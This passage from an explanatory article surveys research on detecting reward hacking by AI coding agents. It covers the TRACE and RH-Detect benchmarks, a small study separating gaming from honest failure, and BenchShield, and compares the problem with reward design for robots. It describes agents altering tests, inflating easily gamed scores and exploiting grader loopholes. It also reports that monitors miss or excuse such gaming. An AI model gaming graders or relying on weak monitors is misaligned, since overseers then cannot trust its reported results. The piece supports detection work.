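Since no grader is perfect, developers also use language models to read transcripts and flag gaming of the grader. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a test of this ability. TRACE has 517 transcripts of coding sessions, of which 249 contain no gaming, and it sorts the gaming in the rest into 54 categories. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and three software engineers checked them.

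The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several. These are F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over gamed and honest transcripts, so they are not the share of gaming that GPT-5.2 caught. On the full set, a coin toss would score about 50%. A detector with no false alarms would score 45% if it caught one gamed transcript in eight.

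Models recognised mechanical gaming, such as altered tests, better than gaming that depended on the purpose of the task. They also tended to excuse gaming when the user in the transcript had accepted the result or the agent had been open about what it did.

The later *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. It combined several collections, including TRACE, and tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 examples. The best two classified more than 93% correctly. The four strongest models scored only 76% to 83% on TRACE and MALT, another collection of long sessions with tools, 11 to 16 points lower than on the other collections. The TRACE study used different models, prompts and measures, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show how much detectors have improved.

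A detector also has to distinguish gaming from honest failure, which is usually far more common. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, had a small Llama model match orders with delivery records. The model saw a score that was easy to inflate, and a private program checked the real result. The 60 runs included 14 attempts at gaming and 35 honest failures.

| Detector | Gaming caught | Honest failures flagged |
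|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Program with two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

The program did so well because Kezendirane had used the same two rules to label the runs. A few lines of code may be the best detector for gaming that someone has already described. Neither rule covered a third way of inflating the score. In 30 scripted runs that used this method, Gemini usually described the agent's action correctly but never flagged it.

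A transcript may lack the necessary evidence, such as which files reached the grader. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a detector that read only transcripts was 36% accurate at telling whether an agent had used a loophole. BenchShield, which also used records from the computer running the test, was 96% accurate.

### What carries over from robots

Much of the advice for robot rewards also applies here. Trying the reward code on known good and bad behaviour is even easier, because an engineer can rerun a corrected test on thousands of saved answers without training anything. Developers still need a separate measure of success that the model isn't trained to optimise. Google Cloud's advice to reduce the weight of a sub-score that dominates the others would also work for a walking robot.

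The calculations about repeated bonuses matter much less when a grader gives a single reward for the final answer, because the model can't collect that reward twice. There is also little need for potential-based shaping. The calculations would matter again if a developer added rewards for intermediate steps. The more typical fault is a condition that too many answers satisfy, which adding up rewards won't reveal.

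Watching the trainee is also less reliable for language models than for robots. A video shows what a robot did, but a transcript is partly the account of the model being trained. Developers therefore need a record from outside that model's workspace, even when the transcript looks complete.
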